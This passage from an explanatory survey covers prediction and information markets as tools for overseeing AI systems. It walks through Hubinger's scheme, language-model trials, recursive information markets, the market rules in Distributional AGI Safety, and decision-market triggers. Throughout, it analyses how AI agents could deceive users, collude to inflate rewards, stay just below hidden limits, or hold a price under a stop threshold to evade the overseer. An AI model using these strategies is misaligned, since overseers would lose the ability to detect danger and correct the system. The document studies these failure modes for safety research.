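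Hubinger replied that an adversary that is myopic in the intended sense should consider only the direct effect of its present argument, not how its habits affect the forecaster's training. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether the proposed training methods would produce such an adversary.

Another objection, especially important for large programs, is that the simple version of Hubinger's scheme can take many more steps than AI debate, a rival proposal in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Suppose a person must find the sum of 1,000 numbers but can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. The person needs about 1,000 steps in Hubinger's simple scheme but only about ten in debate, where the AI systems can narrow the dispute to the half of the list with the wrong sum, then to half of that, until they reach an addition the person can check. Hubinger suggested letting the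 adversary cite the forecaster's answers to smaller questions. The critic answered that outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is smaller, and that two wrong answers could then support each other in a circle.

Even if training succeeds, the forecaster predicts what a person would come to believe, and Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one. He also guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a forecaster that tried to trick its users when asked questions much harder than those in training.

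### Trials with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that openly available language models could play both parts, but left out the training steps and did not measure whether the method worked. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy, also without training the models for the task.

In Gho and colleagues' version, a language model acts as market maker and gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy of the same model acts as trader. It writes one sentence to raise or lower the probability as much as possible, and is instructed not to make up information. The market maker then judges the question again. The exchange ends after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the last judgement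 with that of the first.

They tested 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Question set | Five GPT models | Seven Qwen models | Four Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
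| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The averages make the gains look much more general than they are. Accuracy rose in 33 of the 35 tests of Qwen models, but in only 25 of the 45 tests of the other two families. Llama 70B's 17-point gain on TruthfulQA accounts for most of the average Llama gain on that benchmark. Medium-sized models tended to gain most. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models cannot revise a probability sensibly, while the largest start with higher accuracy and may stick too closely to their first answer.

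Part of the improvement may come from letting a model think again. Comparing the method with a model that reviews its own answer the same number of times would show how much the trader contributes. Gho and colleagues did compare the method with debate, and report final accuracy up to 8 points higher than debate's, although debate sometimes raised accuracy more from its own starting point.

These trials provide little evidence about whether the method would work as oversight. Both participants were copies of one model, so they could easily share a blind spot, as the copies did in Begin and colleagues' markets. The researchers also knew the right answers, which a real overseer would not. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not test deceptive agents. They expect the market maker's scrutiny of earlier arguments to give some protection.

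*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* tested a simpler use of stakes in a 2025 pilot. Language models bet play money on how well other models would perform, and the size of each bet served as a machine-readable measure of the model's confidence. The paper suggests using panels of such forecasters to choose between models, or as a cheap second opinion where human evaluation is expensive. It states that the pilot does not solve the design problems of a full market.

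### Markets that pay for information

A price can be wrong because an agent has revealed only the convenient part of what it knows. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) addresses this by letting the overseer buy information directly. It builds on an earlier design in which a buyer posts a decision, such as whether to use a program, and sellers offer relevant facts at a price. The buyer's language model reads the offers and passes on only those it selects for purchase. The information can therefore be assessed before the buyer pays for it, without the seller giving it away.

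The buyer can still overpay for a fact that misleads without its context. Suppose a program has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. A warning from a scanning tool raises this to 40 per cent, but learning that the tool often raises false alarms on such code lowers it to 20 per cent. If the buyer pays as an LMSR with b = 100 would, the warning alone earns the seller an average of 31.1 dollars by the buyer's estimate, while both facts together earn only 4.4, so a seller who knows both will not mention the false alarms.

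Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let the buyer's language model return to the market before it decides and ask for information that would help it judge the warning. Another seller can earn money by supplying that information. The model can then seek help in judging that answer, and so on to a fixed depth. Every fact it buys along the way must remain available for the original decision. In their example, a person choosing a meal learns that raw legumes are toxic and rice is unhealthy, then learns that boiling removes the toxins. If the person uses the fact about boiling only to judge the first warning and then forgets it, they will eat the rice.

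They prove that a buyer that draws every inference perfectly expects, before seeing what is on offer, to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that relies only on purchased information. They have built a working server but have not tested whether buyers make better decisions with it.

A related proposal for training AI systems generalises Hubinger's. Copies of a model take turns to supply information, and after each turn the overseer notes what it would now decide. At the end, with all the information available, the overseer rewards each contribution according to how much it estimates that contribution improved the decision. Hubinger's adversary earns a reward for any movement, but these copies earn one only if the overseer still regards the change as an improvement at the end. The number of turns has no fixed limit, because a fixed group of copies could collude to raise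 their joint reward. A newcomer that can profit by exposing them makes collusion harder.

In equilibrium, the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably overturn, and the rest stay silent. This may still not be the best information. In the paper's counterexample, a correct warning is open to a misleading rebuttal that costs little to make, but answering the rebuttal costs 100 units, so no copy gives the warning. A similar case could arise with code if a fault appeared only in a test that was expensive to run. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how bad the outcome can be, based on the cost of defending the right answer, but have not yet done so.

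The scheme gives copies of the model a large reward for correcting an omission, but they can't supply a fact the model has missed because they all have the same information. The overseer also bases the rewards on its own final estimate, so if it never learns of a fault, it will reward the copies that said nothing was wrong.

### Market rules in "Distributional AGI Safety"

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a different kind of market, in which AI agents buy and sell services. The Google DeepMind researchers expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first arise from many specialised agents that delegate work to one another. The overseer in their plan monitors the pattern of trading, rather than reading a probability from a price, and intervenes when the agents as a group become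 dangerous.

They propose many rules, several of which would also suit a prediction market:

- **Separation.** Agents trade inside a controlled environment. Monitored channels connect it to the internet and the financial system, and people approve actions with outside effects.
- **Identity.** Each agent has a permanent cryptographic identity linked to its legal owner.
- **Stakes.** An agent deposits money before it takes on risky work, and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.
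- **Taxes.** Agents pay for harm to others, for example when they fill a shared database with repetitive text. A small tax on every interaction would discourage floods of automated activity.
- **Circuit breakers.** Warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions, trigger higher fees, limits on particular agents or a general pause.
- **AI judges.** Where software cannot check automatically whether an agent has met a contract, an AI judge decides.

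Identifying the owner of each account would reveal when one trader is behind five accounts, but two different owners may well run the same model. Tomašev and colleagues also want software that searches for circular trades and price-fixing.

Stakes have the same problem as the sample of audits. If an agent can gain $1,000 from dishonest work and the overseer catches it one time in 20, the stake must be at least $20,000 to remove the expected profit. The taxes can discourage useful trades. With b = 100, an agent that corrects a price from 0.85 to 0.90 expects to earn about $1.09, so a fee of $1.10 would deter the correction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that taxing interactions has risks.

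Honest resolution depends heavily on the AI judges. The paper proposes using judges from independent bodies, with strict performance checks and protection against manipulation. It also predicts that capable agents will keep just below any fixed limit they know about, so it proposes hiding the conditions that trigger an intervention. For example, if the company kept secret that it skips inspections above 0.80, a developer would not know exactly how far to push the audit price.

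Many layers of defence can make up for the weakness of any one rule if the layers fail for different reasons, but agents, judges and monitors built on similar models could all miss the same thing. Powerful people or the agents themselves might also capture central control of the market. Tomašev and colleagues offer the framework as a research agenda and say that many of its measures still need development. They report no experiment testing whether the rules work together.

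### When a high price stops the system

A fixed trigger can defeat its own purpose here, as it can with banks. Suppose an overseer stops an AI system whenever the price of the contract "this will cause harm" passes 0.5. Traders who find a serious danger and buy until the price reaches 0.9 lose money, because the overseer stops the system, no harm follows and the contract pays nothing. They do better to keep the price just below 0.5, so that the system keeps running and the contract probably pays.

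In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) gives a hospital version of the problem. The hospital provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent, and for some patients this care cuts the risk from 90 to 20 per cent. For one of these patients, a forecaster whose only goal is accuracy should predict exactly 70 per cent. The patient then receives no extra care, and the prediction is 20 points too low. Any higher prediction would trigger the care and be more than 50 points too high.

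The overseer could void the contract and refund all bets if it stops the system. The price is then meant to show the chance of harm if the system runs. Traders no longer lose money by giving a warning, but they don't earn any either. Suppose b is 100, the price is 0.1 and an agent knows that the true chance of harm is 0.9. If the agent raises the price to 0.9, the overseer stops the system and the agent gets its money back. If it raises the price only to 0.49, the system runs and the agent expects to earn 137.4 dollars. Refunds also let a competitor raise a false alarm at no cost by pushing the price for a safe system above 0.5.

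The overseer can restore the reward for honesty by acting at random in a share of cases. It could let 5 per cent of the systems above the threshold run anyway, and multiply all gains and losses in those cases by 20. The agent then expects to earn 175.8 dollars by raising the price to 0.9, more than it would by stopping at 0.49. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders don't need to know the exact probability of each action, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being taken.

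Keeping traders honest this way means that, out of 100 systems that each have a 90 per cent chance of causing harm, about five would run and four or five would cause it. Letting a smaller share run would be safer, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that it would make the payouts more extreme. If the overseer lets one system in 1,000 run, it could lose over $69,000 on a single contract with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.5. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action just because a random draw selects it. Traders who doubt the commitment would go back to holding the price at 0.49.

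For code, the overseer can often avoid this choice by having the contract pay when an audit finds a serious fault. Auditors can then examine a random sample of the stopped programs without anyone deploying them. *Proxy Forecasting* similarly uses forecasts of a substitute for the outcome, so the overseer can always choose the action that looks best. In both cases, the substitute must closely track the outcome. An audit may find a coding error but miss a harm that appears only when many people use the system.

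Hudson proposes making forecasters compete instead. Two or more agents predict what will happen if the overseer runs the system and what will happen if it doesn't. Each agent's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add to zero. Steering the overseer towards the more predictable action makes everyone's forecast easier and gives nobody an advantage. If one agent exaggerates how safe the system is and the overseer runs it, an honest rival scores higher. Hudson proves that this lets the overseer take its preferred action every time. In experiments in a simple simulated environment, the method also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

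The proof assumes that every agent knows the true probabilities. If all of them have overlooked the same danger, their scores are equal and none has a reason to change its forecast. An owner who controls all the agents could also have them agree on a false forecast without lowering their scores. And because every agent's average score is zero in equilibrium, the scores alone would not repay an independent agent for the 20 dollars it spent reading the code.
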